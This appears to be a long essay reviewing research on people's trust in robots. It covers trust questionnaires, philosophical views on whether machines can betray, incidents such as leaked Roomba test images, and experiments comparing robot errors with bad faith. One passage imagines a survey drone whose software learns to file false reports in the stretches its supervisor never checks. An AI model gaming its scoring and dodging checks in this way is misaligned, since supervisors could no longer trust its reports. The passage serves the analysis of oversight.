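| Ethical | It follows most of the airport's procedures | It follows all of them | It disregards them |
| Sincere | It selects travellers | It gives the reason | It does not give the real reason |

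All four scores changed depending on whether the robot had got better or worse, but the performance ratings (reliable and capable) were easier to shift than the moral ones (ethical and sincere). The direction of the robot's change accounted for 43 percent of the variation in how much reliable scores moved, 39 percent for capable scores, and 17 percent each for ethical and sincere scores.

The reliable and capable scores rose and fell together, though, and so did the ethical and sincere scores. News about reliability, for example, affected more than the reliable score. When Ullman and Malle looked for groups among the changes in the 16 items, they found two, one with the eight performance items and the other with the eight moral items. They note that the two groups behaved quite similarly, and they claim only "partial support" for the idea that trust has several dimensions.

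The result supports a distinction between performance trust and moral trust, but it provides little evidence about honesty. Only the changes in reliability and ethics had a clear effect. The changes in sincerity and capability explained at most 3 percent of the variation. The sincerity change may have had little effect because a robot that "does not communicate the real reason" could be lying or just keeping quiet, and travellers may not expect a security officer to explain a pat-down. The ethical change is ambiguous too, since a robot that disregards procedures might be malfunctioning. This may be one reason some changes also affected scores they were not meant to affect.

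Ullman got a clearer result with version 2 in the final study of his thesis, according to Malle and Ullman's later summary. All five scores responded differently to different kinds of news about a robot or a person. News about kindness, for instance, changed the benevolent score more than any other score, and no other kind of news changed that score as much. This is closer to what a questionnaire with five separate dimensions should show.

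### How well the versions have held up

Both versions are internally consistent, meaning that someone who rates a robot highly on one word in a group tends to rate it highly on the others. On the usual measure, where 1 is perfect, the four groups in version 1 scored between 0.79 and 0.92. But consistency doesn't prove that a questionnaire measures what its makers intend. People might rate a robot as sincere, candid and genuine just because they like it.

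The different qualities may not be fully distinct. Malle and Ullman report that scores for them often correlate above 0.5, and that statistical analyses of ratings usually find two groups rather than four or five. They answer that even when two qualities are closely correlated in general, one can change without the other in particular cases. For example, taller people tend to be heavier, but a diet changes only their weight.

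*Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) gives the moral side some independent support. It presents a questionnaire for AI agents with separate scales for cognitive and affective, or emotional, trust. When its items were analysed together with the MDMT's, several of the ethical and sincere items formed a third group. If people had used the moral words only to mean that the agent was competent or likeable, those items should have joined one of the other two groups.

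Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, which assesses questionnaires used in robot research, checked both versions of the MDMT against 13 guidelines for developing a scale. Version 1 met eight (62 percent). It lost points partly because the paper they reviewed did not report a test of validity, or whether the scale measures what it should. Version 2 met only three (23 percent), mostly because much of the information is not in the paper they assessed but, as the reviewers note, in Ullman's thesis. In that thesis, *Developing a Multi-Dimensional Model and Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2021), Ullman says he validated the MDMT for both robots and people.

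Korpan objects to how the MDMT was validated. In the studies for both versions, people read sentences about robots online and never met one, so the MDMT may not work as well when people deal with an actual robot. He also points out that 76.5 percent of the validation sample for version 2 described themselves as non-Hispanic white or Euro-American, so the sample represents neither the United States nor the world.

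Malle and Ullman agree that more validation is needed but say it is hard to do, because human-robot research has few established tests against which to check a new scale. In his talk slides, *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, Malle says that trust responds to evidence about each of the five qualities for humans, robots and AI, but he lists the paper on the dimensions as still in preparation. A list of his publications hosted by Brown University, which runs into 2026, includes no journal article devoted to validating version 2. The problem extends beyond the MDMT. In *A Meta-Analysis of HAI Trust Questionnaires*, Razin (2023) describes the validation of trust questionnaires in general as "highly variable".

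### Does the question create the answer?

A more basic objection is that people may have no opinion about a robot's sincerity until a researcher asks for one. Someone who has only wondered whether a security robot works may see the word "sincere", feel obliged to answer, and pick a number. Or she may use the word loosely, as people do when they call an old car faithful. Ullman and Malle's 2019 study is open to this objection because rating the robot on all the moral words prompted every participant to think about its morals before learning how its behaviour had changed.

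Chita-Tegmark, Law, Rabb and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, tested whether people think words like "principled" apply to robots. They showed participants a non-humanoid robot in a fire evacuation and let them mark items as not applicable to that robot or to robots in general. A further study used a humanoid robot that played a game. Participants marked several items as not applicable, including "This robot is principled".

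That is a problem for any study that asks moral questions without an opt-out, since some answers could come from people who think the question makes no sense. But how often people rejected an item depended on the robot and the situation, even when their answer was that the word did not apply to robots in general. So some people who seemed to reject the idea of a principled robot were probably reacting to the particular robot they were rating. Malle and Ullman would keep the moral items and use the "Does Not Fit" option to identify cases where people find them absurd.

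In his slides, Malle says that 20 percent of people decline to judge robots on moral trustworthiness, so most are willing to, though more decline when the robot is simpler or looks simpler. He also reports that 70 percent of people consider it suitable to blame robots and AI. That makes it less likely that the moral ratings come only from the MDMT's wording, although participants in the blame studies were also answering researchers' questions.

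The weak result for sincerity in the 2019 study also counts against the idea that people just give the answer a question seems to invite. Participants read that a robot was not giving its real reason, and then rated its sincerity. If they had been trying to oblige the researchers, their ratings should have fallen sharply, but the ratings hardly changed. This makes the ratings look less like an artefact of the questions, but it also means the study provides little evidence that people care about a robot's honesty.

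Priming also does not easily explain why moral and performance ratings sometimes diverge. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a small laboratory study with usable data from 14 participants, moral trust fell significantly after a robot violated people's trust, but performance trust did not. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), however, none of the reported MDMT scores, including the transparency score, differed significantly between versions of a healthcare robot that varied in transparency and sociability.

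Using moral words loosely need not be a problem either. When the coastline supervisor calls her drone sincere, she may mean only that its reports won't mislead her. She can believe that without thinking it has a conscience, since deception, as defined earlier, doesn't require one. It becomes a problem if she uses the word even more loosely, to mean that the drone's reports are accurate. Then she would be rating its performance again in moral terms, and would mark it down as much for a bug in its logging software as for a false report that served its objective.

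A better test would look at what people do. Malle and Ullman suggest checking whether the different scores predict different outcomes. For example, a researcher could give supervisors two drones with equally good flying records and see whether those who rated a drone less sincere spent more time checking its reports against the video. If they did, the moral items would be measuring something that affects how people supervise a robot, whatever they meant by the words. But Law and Scheutz found that experimenters have rarely measured behaviour that depends on anything besides a robot's performance.

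## The case that integrity belongs to the people behind the robot

Several philosophers and sociologists agree with people who decline to rate a robot's sincerity. On their view, a drone can be good or bad at surveying a coast, but not honest or dishonest. If its report is false, the supervisor should ask about the people who wrote its software, sold it and put it to work.

### Betrayal and disappointment

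The argument starts from the distinction between trusting people and relying on them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier describes a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. Customers may have no choice but to keep shopping there. Even after they stop trusting anyone, they can still rely on other people's fear of the new security guards and on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits.

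For Baier, trusting someone differs from merely relying on her because it means depending on her good will. To trust someone is to accept that she could harm you out of ill will or indifference, while not expecting her to. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were counting on his habits and not on his good will.

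Baier also compares trusting to entrusting, in which one person leaves something she values in another's care and gives them some discretion about how to look after it. Someone who watches constantly hasn't left much in the other person's care. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) notes that philosophers often connect trust with not monitoring, whereas Mayer and colleagues' definition applies with or without monitoring. By the philosophers' standard, Xu's constantly attentive supervisor might only be relying on her drone rather than trusting it, even if the drone were a person.

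### From people to AI

Mark Ryan applied the distinction to AI in reply to an expert group of the European Commission, which wanted people to be able to trust AI systems themselves as well as the organisations around them. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, finds five components in philosophical accounts of trust:

- confidence that someone will do a thing
- belief that he is competent to do it
- vulnerability to what he does
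- the possibility that he will betray the trust
- a belief about why he will do it

He thinks AI can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability, but not those of betrayal and motive.

Philosophers disagree about which motives count. On the affective account, the trusted person must act out of good will and be moved by the thought that someone is counting on him. Ryan argues that AI can't meet this condition because it feels nothing. On the normative account, the trusted person must have a commitment he can be blamed for breaking, and Ryan argues that AI is not a proper target of blame. That leaves the rational account, on which trust is a prediction and motives don't matter. Ryan says this is reliance rather than trust. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. The staff can predict his behaviour, but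 few people would say that the staff trust him. Xu's performance-only definition is close to the rational account, so Ryan would presumably say that Xu measured reliance.

Other writers reach the same conclusion from different starting points. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) uses Russell Hardin's theory that I trust you only if I believe your interests include mine, and concludes that AI systems have no motivation to act in anyone's interests. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, argue from sociology that a robot can disappoint people but can't betray them. They add that researchers in social robotics have almost entirely ignored trust in institutions, although institutions design, build and deploy the robots.

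Ryan also worries that, in practice, calling a machine trustworthy lets its makers avoid responsibility. If a self-driving car crashes because of a fault in its decision-making software, he says, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to disclaim responsibility on the grounds that the car was acting autonomously. Similarly, users of the auction site eBay rely on its algorithms to work, but they trust the company to protect them from scams.

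### The argument in steps

The reasoning comes to this:

1. Trust can be betrayed, while reliance can only be disappointed.
2. Only someone who can act from good will or obligation, and whom others can blame, can betray.
3. A robot has no good will and no obligations, and nobody can sensibly blame it.
4. So people can rely on a robot but can't properly trust it.
5. The people who design, sell and operate it do have motives, and others can blame them.
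6. So questions about good faith concern those people.

The opening claim depends partly on how "trust" is defined. Lee and See's definition doesn't mention betrayal, and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher, argues that people can have a "quasi trust" in machines that appear to them as social beings. Ryan calls that misplaced trust. The label matters little to a supervisor who receives a false report, since she loses as much by relying on it as by trusting it.

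The claim that robots lack good will is hard to dispute for a coastline drone. But Ryan limits his paper to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and sets general AI aside as speculative, so his conclusion doesn't automatically apply to robots that run on more general systems.

People also disagree about whether those behind a robot can always be blamed for what it does. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody controls a learning machine well enough to be fairly held responsible for its actions. Ryan replies that somebody has to answer for the harm, and that companies already have a duty to sell safe products even when those products behave unexpectedly. Ryan seems right about responsibility, but a company can be responsible for harm without having acted in bad faith.

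Suppose the drone's engineers are honest but haven't noticed that their score rewards false entries. They have been careless, perhaps negligent, but nobody tried to mislead the supervisor. If she investigates only the honesty of the people involved, she will clear everyone and still have a drone that files false reports. So the last step doesn't always follow, even if all the others are true.

### Could a robot betray someone after all?

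John Danaher thinks some robots could deceive. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), he says that a robot deceives when it uses a signal, such as a statement or gesture, in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to it, and when this serves an ulterior end. That end can be the robot's own or a third party's. He sees nothing strange in saying a robot has an end, because even a simple algorithm has an output it is meant to produce.

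He distinguishes deception by what the signal is about:

| Form | What the robot does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External state | Misleads about the world | A diagnostic robot exaggerates an illness so that the patient pays for treatment |
| Superficial state | Suggests a capacity or feeling it lacks | A robot seems to look at someone but can't see |
| Hidden state | Conceals a capacity it has | A robot turns its eyes away while a hidden camera records |

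Danaher argues that most supposed cases of superficial state deception are not deception. He says behaviour is the best evidence anyone has of another's inner states, whether a spouse's or a machine's. If a robot consistently acts as though it cares about its owner, and in enough different ways, she is entitled to treat the care as genuine. Danaher's claim is about evidence, and he leaves open what is going on inside the robot. If he is right, Ryan can't simply assume that no robot has good will.

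Danaher takes his account of betrayal from Avishai Margalit, who contrasts thick relations, such as friendships, with thin ones, such as a sale. On this account, betrayal gives the betrayed person good reason to re-evaluate a thick relation. Danaher thinks a companion robot can share enough of a person's life to be in a thick relation with her, and would then betray her if it secretly recorded her for someone else. Some companies advertise their robots as loyal. AFP's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) quotes the promise that "It will never betray you, will always be loyal to you". Danaher holds that makers who market robots as companions should not escape duties of loyalty on the grounds that the robots are machines.

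None of this helps the coastline supervisor much. Danaher says that self-driving cars and robot baristas may stay in thin relations with the people who use them, and the same is surely true of a survey drone. The law places special duties of loyalty on lawyers and trustees, and Danaher also suggests that lawmakers could extend such duties to some robots, or to the companies that make and control them.

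Danaher also shares much of Ryan's concern with the people behind the machine. In the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Cyrano courts Roxane with letters that she believes another man, Christian, has written. Danaher recommends asking whose motives a deceptive robot's signals really serve. Often they will serve a designer or manufacturer, who is then in Cyrano's position. But he allows that a sophisticated robot might learn to deceive as a step towards some other goal, and in that case there may be no person behind the deception.

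### Misleading reports without a mind

That possibility leads to a different reply that doesn't depend on feelings or friendship. People have to guard against a system that misleads them in pursuit of an objective, whether or not it has an inner life.

Two papers make partial progress by defining deception in terms of the person deceived. *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2020) argues that robots can create false beliefs without anyone intending it, and that the deception is wrong when it does harm. *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021) also focuses on the effects on the recipient. But effects alone are too broad a test for a supervisor, because they don't distinguish false entries caused by a logging bug, such as those after GPS dropouts, from false entries that serve the drone's objective.

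She needs to separate the two because they call for different checks. Suppose a survey has 100 stretches, the log falsely marks 10 of them as done, and she compares 20 with the video. If the errors come from GPS dropouts and she picks the 20 at random, she should find about two and can estimate that there are about ten in all. Now suppose she always checks the same 20 stretches, and the software has learned from past surveys that false entries lower its score when she catches them. She may find no errors and conclude that the log is perfect. She needs to vary her checks or change how the software is scored, whether or not the drone feels anything.

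Ryan could accept all this and still call the supervisor's attitude reliance, since people inspect ladders too. Baier's shop example is also compatible with this. Customers who no longer trust the shopkeeper can still rely on him by considering what he wants and what he stands to lose, so reliance in Baier's sense can involve close attention to motives. A supervisor who merely relies on her drone may still have to ask whether its objective rewards misleading her, which is a question about integrity as the word applies to a machine.

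### The photographs from test Roombas

The position is most convincing when the robot works and the people behind it cause the trouble. Pringle (2023) reported in *Fortune* that in 2020 iRobot asked employees and paid volunteers to run test versions of its Roomba robot vacuum at home and help it gather data. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet That Was Shared* (2022) identifies the vacuums as development versions of the J7. iRobot sent images to Scale AI, a company that hires contractors to label pictures for training AI. According to MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), gig workers in Venezuela then posted at least 15 of them in social media groups where they talked about their work. One image showed a woman on the toilet, and others showed a minor.

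The testers knew they were helping to collect data, and Entrepreneur reported that they were warned to keep anything sensitive out of the rooms the robots would clean. They say they did not know how many people might see the pictures. About a dozen told MIT Technology Review that iRobot had misled them and that they had not consented to a global supply chain in which strangers could look at their faces, according to IAPP's *Roomba beta testers claim iRobot misled them about personal data usage* (2023). Colin Angle, iRobot's chief executive, answered that the company was investigating and was ending its relationship with the service provider that had leaked the images. He also said that iRobot had sold no customer data, and distinguished customers from testers.

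The vacuums had done what iRobot wanted, which was to move around homes and record what they saw. One tester called the affair "a violation of trust", and it would be odd to think he meant that the vacuum had violated it. He also asked where the accountability was, and looking to the people instead of the robot doesn't settle which of them is accountable. Angle blamed the contractor who leaked the pictures. But the testers complained mainly about what iRobot had told them, and that complaint would still have applied if no picture had leaked.

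### People steering robots from elsewhere

Remote operation also raises the issue, because a person may be moving the robot's arms. 1X Technologies sells a household humanoid called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that NEO can do only the most basic tasks, such as opening a door, by itself. For anything harder, the owner schedules a session in which a 1X employee in California controls the robot and can see and hear through it. 1X discloses this, so nobody is deceiving the owner about who is in control. The company also says that owners can opt out of some data collection and sharing, and its chief executive describes remote operation as a way to train the robot to work alone. Still, an owner deciding whether to let NEO into her bedroom is mostly deciding whether to trust 1X and its staff.

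At an event on 10 October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots danced, served guests and talked with them. The Japanese website 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's Remember Who Did What"), an anonymous source that cites Business Insider Japan, says reporters found that people had controlled much of this remotely, and that investors and analysts called the presentation misleading. Tesla's side and a sympathetic executive at the chipmaker Nvidia replied that remote operation is itself technically demanding and a step towards autonomy. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the audience had been led to think the robots were acting alone.

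The Optimus case differs from the Roomba case in a way that matters for the performance-only definition. The testers could judge for themselves how well a vacuum cleaned. A spectator who thinks a remotely operated robot is autonomous has a mistaken view of its *performance*, and she has it because of how people presented the robot. Demonstrations often leave the point unclear. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), from a little-known website, checked videos by robot makers in October 2026 and found that three of ten stated that the robot was autonomous, all from one company, while five didn't say. (One was partly labelled, and the site could not check the last.)

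### What is left of the performance-only definition

If robots have no integrity, Xu was right to leave it out of his model of the robot. OPTIMo's trust number can represent a supervisor's confidence in the drone's flying, and Ryan would only need to rename the number.

But the assumption that the drone means well then depends on trusting somebody. Xu's participants had to take his word about the robot's programming because they couldn't check it. That was reasonable in a laboratory at McGill, but elsewhere the people giving the assurance may be selling the drone, storing its video or writing the software it uses to grade its own flying.

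A supervisor has to consider the people behind the drone when she decides whether to use it, where to fly it and how much of its work to leave unwatched. She may be right to decide differently about two drones with identical flight records if one maker publishes how its software scores a survey and lets her compare the logs with the raw video, while the other asks her to accept the report without checking it.

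## Do people judge a robot's bad faith differently from its mistakes?

People may react as though a robot has betrayed them, whether or not a robot can betray anyone. If they treat a robot's broken promise as a malfunction, a definition of trust based on performance describes their reactions well enough, and Xu left out little by using it. If they react differently to broken promises and malfunctions, a rating of the robot's performance misses part of what its supervisor thinks of it.

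Earlier research gives some reason to expect either answer. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, describe experiments by Hidalgo and colleagues in which people generally judged humans by their intentions and machines by the outcomes of their decisions. In a related study, people considered a runaway trolley that would kill a group unless someone pulled a lever to divert it towards a smaller group. They blamed humans for pulling the lever and robots for not pulling it. Someone who judges machines by outcomes should be equally annoyed by a skipped stretch of coast whatever the reason for it. But Kox and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which a robot's self-interested behaviour lowered people's opinion of its purpose and process more than their opinion of its performance.

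### Losing the same money for different reasons

To compare bad faith with error fairly, a study must make the participant lose the same amount from each. *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) did this with a game called Checkmate, in which a "banker" lends money to a "runner". The participant was always the banker. She started with $50 of real money and could lend between $1 and $13 in each of five rounds. The runner promised her a return and then had two minutes to collect boxes in a virtual maze while she watched from above. The runner earned more by collecting more boxes, but she never saw how much. The runner then chose how much to send back.

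There were 44 participants. Some had a small humanoid robot, a NAO, as their runner, and the others had a person who was working with the researchers. (In both cases the runner's moves were recordings.) The runner did well and kept its promises for two rounds. In rounds three and four it let the banker down in one of these ways:

- Ability: it ran into buildings and searched places with no boxes.
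- Integrity: it collected as many boxes as before but sent back less than it had promised, without giving a reason.
- Benevolence: it went mainly for red boxes, whose earnings it could not share with the banker.

The banker got back the same proportion of her loan whether the runner had driven badly, kept her money or served itself. Alarcon (2021), in *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, a report for the US Air Force on the wider project, puts that proportion at half, so a banker who lent $10 got back $5. In the fifth round the runner behaved well again.

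After each round, participants rated the runner's ability, benevolence and integrity on a questionnaire based on Mayer and colleagues' scheme. The researchers also recorded how much each participant lent. The table shows effect sizes as partial eta squared, which ranges from 0 to 1 and measures the share of variation associated with a factor after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

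| What the researchers measured | Change from round to round | Kind of violation | Whether the change depended on the kind of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability rating | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Benevolence rating | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Integrity rating | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Amount lent | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

All the effects in the column for change from round to round are statistically significant. In the other two columns, only the effects on ability are. As one would expect, participants rated the runner's ability lower after it drove badly than after it cheated. But its integrity ratings fell no more when it kept their money than when it crashed into buildings, and participants lent it no less money.

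This result seems to support the performance-only definition, but Alarcon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for firm conclusions. With three kinds of violation and two kinds of partner, the experiment had six groups of about seven people each, so it could have detected only a very large difference between kinds of violation.

Participants' ratings of the runner's integrity dropped sharply after every kind of violation, including bad driving. The ratings did not depend much on whether the runner had been unfair.

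The Air Force report covers four studies, for which the project recruited 953 people online and 204 in person. One study used only human partners. There, too, ability violations had the strongest effect on every measure, and integrity and benevolence violations were indistinguishable. The same people would presumably care if a colleague kept half their money, so this result suggests that the weak response to bad faith comes from Checkmate itself and not from a belief that robots have no motives.

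The studies that compared robots with humans disagree. In person, the robot's overall trustworthiness ratings fell further than the human's after ability and benevolence violations, but not after integrity violations. In a later online study, the human's ratings fell further. The in-person study probably includes participants from the conference paper, so the two are not independent evidence. The report is also inconsistent about lending in the in-person study. According to its results chapter, lending did not differ between kinds of violation, but according to a later chapter, ability violations affected lending most.

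### Whether the bad faith was visible

Alarcon suggests that people rated robots and humans alike after the integrity violation because they had no information about why it had happened. This lack of information could also explain why cheating did no more damage than bad driving. A banker could watch a bad driver hit the walls, but when the runner cheated, she saw a normal number of boxes followed by a small payment, and she didn't know what the boxes had earned. The researchers had also told her that the runner could secretly change the level of risk after she made her loan, and that at the highest level a poor round could wipe out the loan. She might have suspected theft, but she could also have blamed the small payment on a gamble.

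Alarcon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot keeping part of the profits may also have confused people, since robots have no use for cash. In line with this, participants rated the robot's integrity higher than the human's after an integrity violation and lower after an ability violation. The researchers suggest that participants may not have thought the robot capable of betraying them. The pattern was not statistically significant, so it is only suggestive.

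*Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021) describes an experimental design that makes the robot's motive easier to see. A person and a robot search for hidden targets over 10 to 15 rounds and should collect only gold ones. In one condition, the robot sometimes picks red targets, each of which loses the team 100 points. In the other, it picks pink targets, which carry the same penalty but add 100 points to the robot's own score. The researchers expected people to attribute the red choices to poor performance and the pink ones to a lack of moral integrity.

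The person can't see or control the robot during a round, but she can discard its score afterwards so that it doesn't affect the team's. This is much like the coastline supervisor's decision whether to accept a report. Despite the colours, a participant might still think that the robot confuses pink with gold, at least until it has done so several times and profited each time.

### One explosion, two explanations

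Kox and colleagues had the robot say why it had let the participant down, which removed most of the guesswork about its reasons. Their 44 participants, mostly Dutch students, played scouts in a computer simulation of a military mission. Half followed a virtual soldier and half followed a virtual four-legged robot, which an experimenter secretly controlled. The partner could detect explosives and led the way. The researchers told participants to inspect the area as thoroughly and quickly as possible and to stay close to their partner.

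The partner first led the participant safely around an explosive. After its next instruction, another explosive went off a few metres ahead of her, startling her but doing no harm. A little later the partner said, in one mission, that it had failed to advise her correctly because its sensor was too weak and, in the other, that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both explanations acknowledged that it had exposed her to danger. Each participant did both missions, in varying order, and rated the partner three times in each. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, with the human and robot partners combined.

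| Explanation | Quality | After the early success | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Weak sensor | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Weak sensor | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Chose speed | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Chose speed | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Chose speed | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Until the partner explained itself, the ratings in the two missions were nearly the same. Afterwards, they were 1.1 points apart on benevolence and 0.6 on integrity, but only 0.2 on ability. A researcher who had asked only about performance would have concluded that people trusted the two partners about equally. How the ratings of each quality changed over time depended significantly on the explanation, with an effect size of 0.17.

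The robot and the human got almost the same ratings throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge machines only by outcomes, because the outcome was the same explosion both times. However, the comparison with a human was weak because both partners were game characters, and even the "human" scored only 2.7 out of 5 for being human-like.

The wording may explain some of the difference. "I failed to advise you correctly" is close to an apology, whereas the partner that chose speed admitted no failure, so participants could have been responding to the apparent remorse as well as to the motive. In their written answers, some participants also distinguished the partner from its sensor, even when the partner was a robot, and seem to have blamed the sensor.

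Choosing speed is also a mild form of bad faith, if it is one at all, because the robot gained nothing for itself and speed was part of the mission. Kox and colleagues chose this kind of violation because they find selfish or greedy robots unrealistic. They think people are more likely to meet a robot programmed to put the team's interests ahead of one member's safety. But the robot didn't mention this priority until after the explosion, and the researchers concede that withholding it may have seemed dishonest. Participants therefore rated the robot lower for a decision they had not agreed to, although it had not lied to them.

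### Robots that do not come when called

People can also mistake a robot's fault for bad faith. Researchers at the University of Bristol ran an experiment over four days in December 2023, described in *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2024) and *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024). Twenty-two people scanned codes with a tablet as they searched a space for imaginary gas leaks with two small wheeled robots. They could inspect five places alone, but at five others they had to call a robot and wait for it. Two experimenters secretly drove the robots. For half the participants, the researchers cut communications for three minutes, so calls for help went unanswered.

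Participants took a lost connection personally, even though it is a technical failure. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) quote one who complained that the robot hadn't come to help and added, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." Participants were especially frustrated when a nearby robot didn't respond. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), another paper from the group, Webb, Huang and colleagues report that people doubted the robots' willingness to help as well as their capabilities.

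That later paper reports a firefighting game in which 38 participants searched a building on screen and needed a robot's help with some of the fires. Halfway through, for 30 seconds, the robot openly refused to come because it was helping somebody else evacuate, which the participants could not see. It told half of them only "I'm busy", and the other half that it had to help someone out of the building first. Participants rated their trust in the robot from 1 to 10 in pop-ups at nine points in the game.

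The explanation did little to reduce the immediate drop in trust, but it helped trust recover later. Average trust fell from 8.1 to 4.3 among people who got no explanation and from 8.0 to 4.7 among those who got one. By the end of the game, it had risen to 7.9 in the group with an explanation but only to 6.2 in the group without one, a statistically significant difference.

The longer trust questionnaire, which participants filled in before and after the game, gives much weaker support. Scores started at about 70 in both groups and fell by 6.4 points without an explanation and by 5.8 with one. That 0.6-point gap is no evidence that the explanation affected trust, although Webb and colleagues stress that only the larger fall was statistically significant. Two items do fit their account, since ratings of the robot's integrity and of whether it acted as part of the team rose in the group given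 an explanation and fell in the other.

The game had no condition in which the robot broke down, so we can't tell from it whether people mind a refusal more than a fault. In both the game and the military simulation, the robot put something else ahead of the participant and said so. People's trust in the robot that was saving a person's life nearly recovered, but their belief in the benevolence of the robot that was saving time fell further. Mayer and colleagues define integrity by principles that the trusting person finds *acceptable*, and rescuing a stranger is easier to accept than saving a few minutes. This may explain the different results, but the experiments also differed in other ways, such as how much danger the participant seemed to be in.

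### Why the results differ

Whether people could see the partner's motive best explains the disagreement. They clearly distinguished bad faith from error in the military simulation, where the partner told them what it had chosen, but made little distinction in Checkmate, where they had to infer the cheating from a small payment. The ratings taken just after the explosion support this. People who didn't yet know the cause lowered all their opinions of the partner, especially of its ability, and the explanation then changed those opinions in different directions.

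Participants may care more about a partner's motives when it endangers them, even in a game, as in the military simulation, than when it loses them a few dollars, as in Checkmate. This could explain why the two studies' results differ. Unequal losses can't explain it, because every violation in Checkmate returned the same proportion of the loan, and the explosion in the military simulation was the same in both missions.

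People may also judge a robot differently depending on whether it is a rival or a teammate. In *I don't believe you* (Sebo et al., 2019), a robot broke a promise in a competitive game and then presented this as a mistake or a choice. People expect an opponent to look after itself, so a broken promise may change their opinion of it less than a teammate's would. The runner in Checkmate is somewhere between the two, since it shares its profits but can also keep them, while the robots in the military and firefighting games had nothing to gain. This could partly explain why bad faith mattered so little in Checkmate. An experiment could test this by using the same game and the same broken promise, with the robot as a teammate for half the participants and an opponent for the rest.

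The most serious problem for anyone who wants to count integrity as a ground for trust is that questionnaires and behaviour give different results. In the military simulation, the robot's motive clearly affected participants' ratings. Kox and colleagues also asked participants whether they would take the partner on another mission. The robot that blamed its sensor scored 3.2 and the one that chose speed scored 2.5, but the explanation had no significant effect overall. In Checkmate, where people risked real money, the kind of violation made no detectable difference to how much they lent. If supervisors say that they mind a robot's motives but treat it the same regardless, a program like OPTIMo, which predicts when they will take over, could leave motives out with little loss of accuracy.

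But these experiments gave participants few ways to act on a suspicion of bad faith. In the military simulation they had to follow the partner, and in the firefighting game they couldn't put out some fires without the robot. Bankers could lend less, but they would do that whether they thought the runner was clumsy or a cheat, so equal loans don't show that they viewed the two the same way. The bankers also made their last loan before the runner's good final round, so the loans couldn't show whether people forgave one kind of violation sooner than another.

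Lending did show one difference between partners. After a violation of any kind, people lent more to the robot than to the human. Alarcon and colleagues had expected people to be harder on the robot after ability and integrity violations. People may have expected the robot to go back to normal, or they may not have held a grudge against it, but the game can't distinguish between these explanations.

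The Bristol researchers have tried measuring trust without asking questions, by tracking how people and robots moved during the gas-leak search. They found that changes in a participant's trust were correlated with how closely her movements matched those of the robot she used most. Webb and Hunt hope that robots could use this as an early warning of falling trust. It wouldn't reveal what the person distrusts about the robot, though, since she might stop moving in step with it whether she thinks it is broken or thinks it has abandoned her. Webb and Hunt also suggest letting participants choose whether to give the robot a subtask or do it themselves. That would be more useful for this question if some subtasks required skill and others required honesty.

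### Repairing trust after each kind of violation

A robot can regain some trust by behaving well, whichever kind of violation lost it. When the runner in Checkmate went back to playing well and paying what it had promised, its ratings rose after all three kinds of violation, but not to their original level. In the firefighting game, trust in the robot that said only "I'm busy" rose from 4.3 to 6.2 as it kept helping.

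What the robot says can add to this, and the effect depends on what went wrong.

| What went wrong | What the robot said | What happened to trust |
|---|---|---|
| It missed an explosive because of a weak sensor | It admitted the failure and gave the cause | Benevolence and integrity recovered almost fully, ability partly |
| It led a scout near an explosive to save time | It explained the choice | Ability rose slightly, integrity stayed low, benevolence fell further |
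| It declined to help because someone else needed rescuing | It gave the reason | Trust recovered almost fully by the end of the game |
| It declined to help for the same reason | It said only that it was busy | Trust recovered partly |

The military simulation had no mission in which the partner stayed silent after the explosion, so nobody knows how much the ratings would have recovered without its words. The clearest sign that the words had an effect is the drop in benevolence ratings after the partner chose speed, at a point when other ratings were rising or steady.

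Webb and colleagues report from Sebo's experiment that an apology can help when people attribute the loss of trust to a lack of competence. The evidence on integrity violations is contradictory. Kox and colleagues cite studies in which denials worked better after integrity violations and apologies worked better after ability violations, but also another study that found the opposite. Esterwood and Robert tested apologies, denials, promises and explanations with a robot that repeatedly let people down. According to Webb and colleagues, no strategy fully repaired people's trust in the robot's integrity, though the repeated violations may have left too little time for trust to recover.

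Trust in a robot's integrity should be harder to repair with words than trust in its ability. A robot that explains that its sensor was weak implies that it was trying to protect the person, while one that honestly explains a choice confirms that it wasn't, or at least that protecting her came second. She also has reason to expect it to make the same choice again. The weak sensor could fail again too, since nobody had replaced it, yet participants' opinion of the partner's ability rose after it told them about the sensor.

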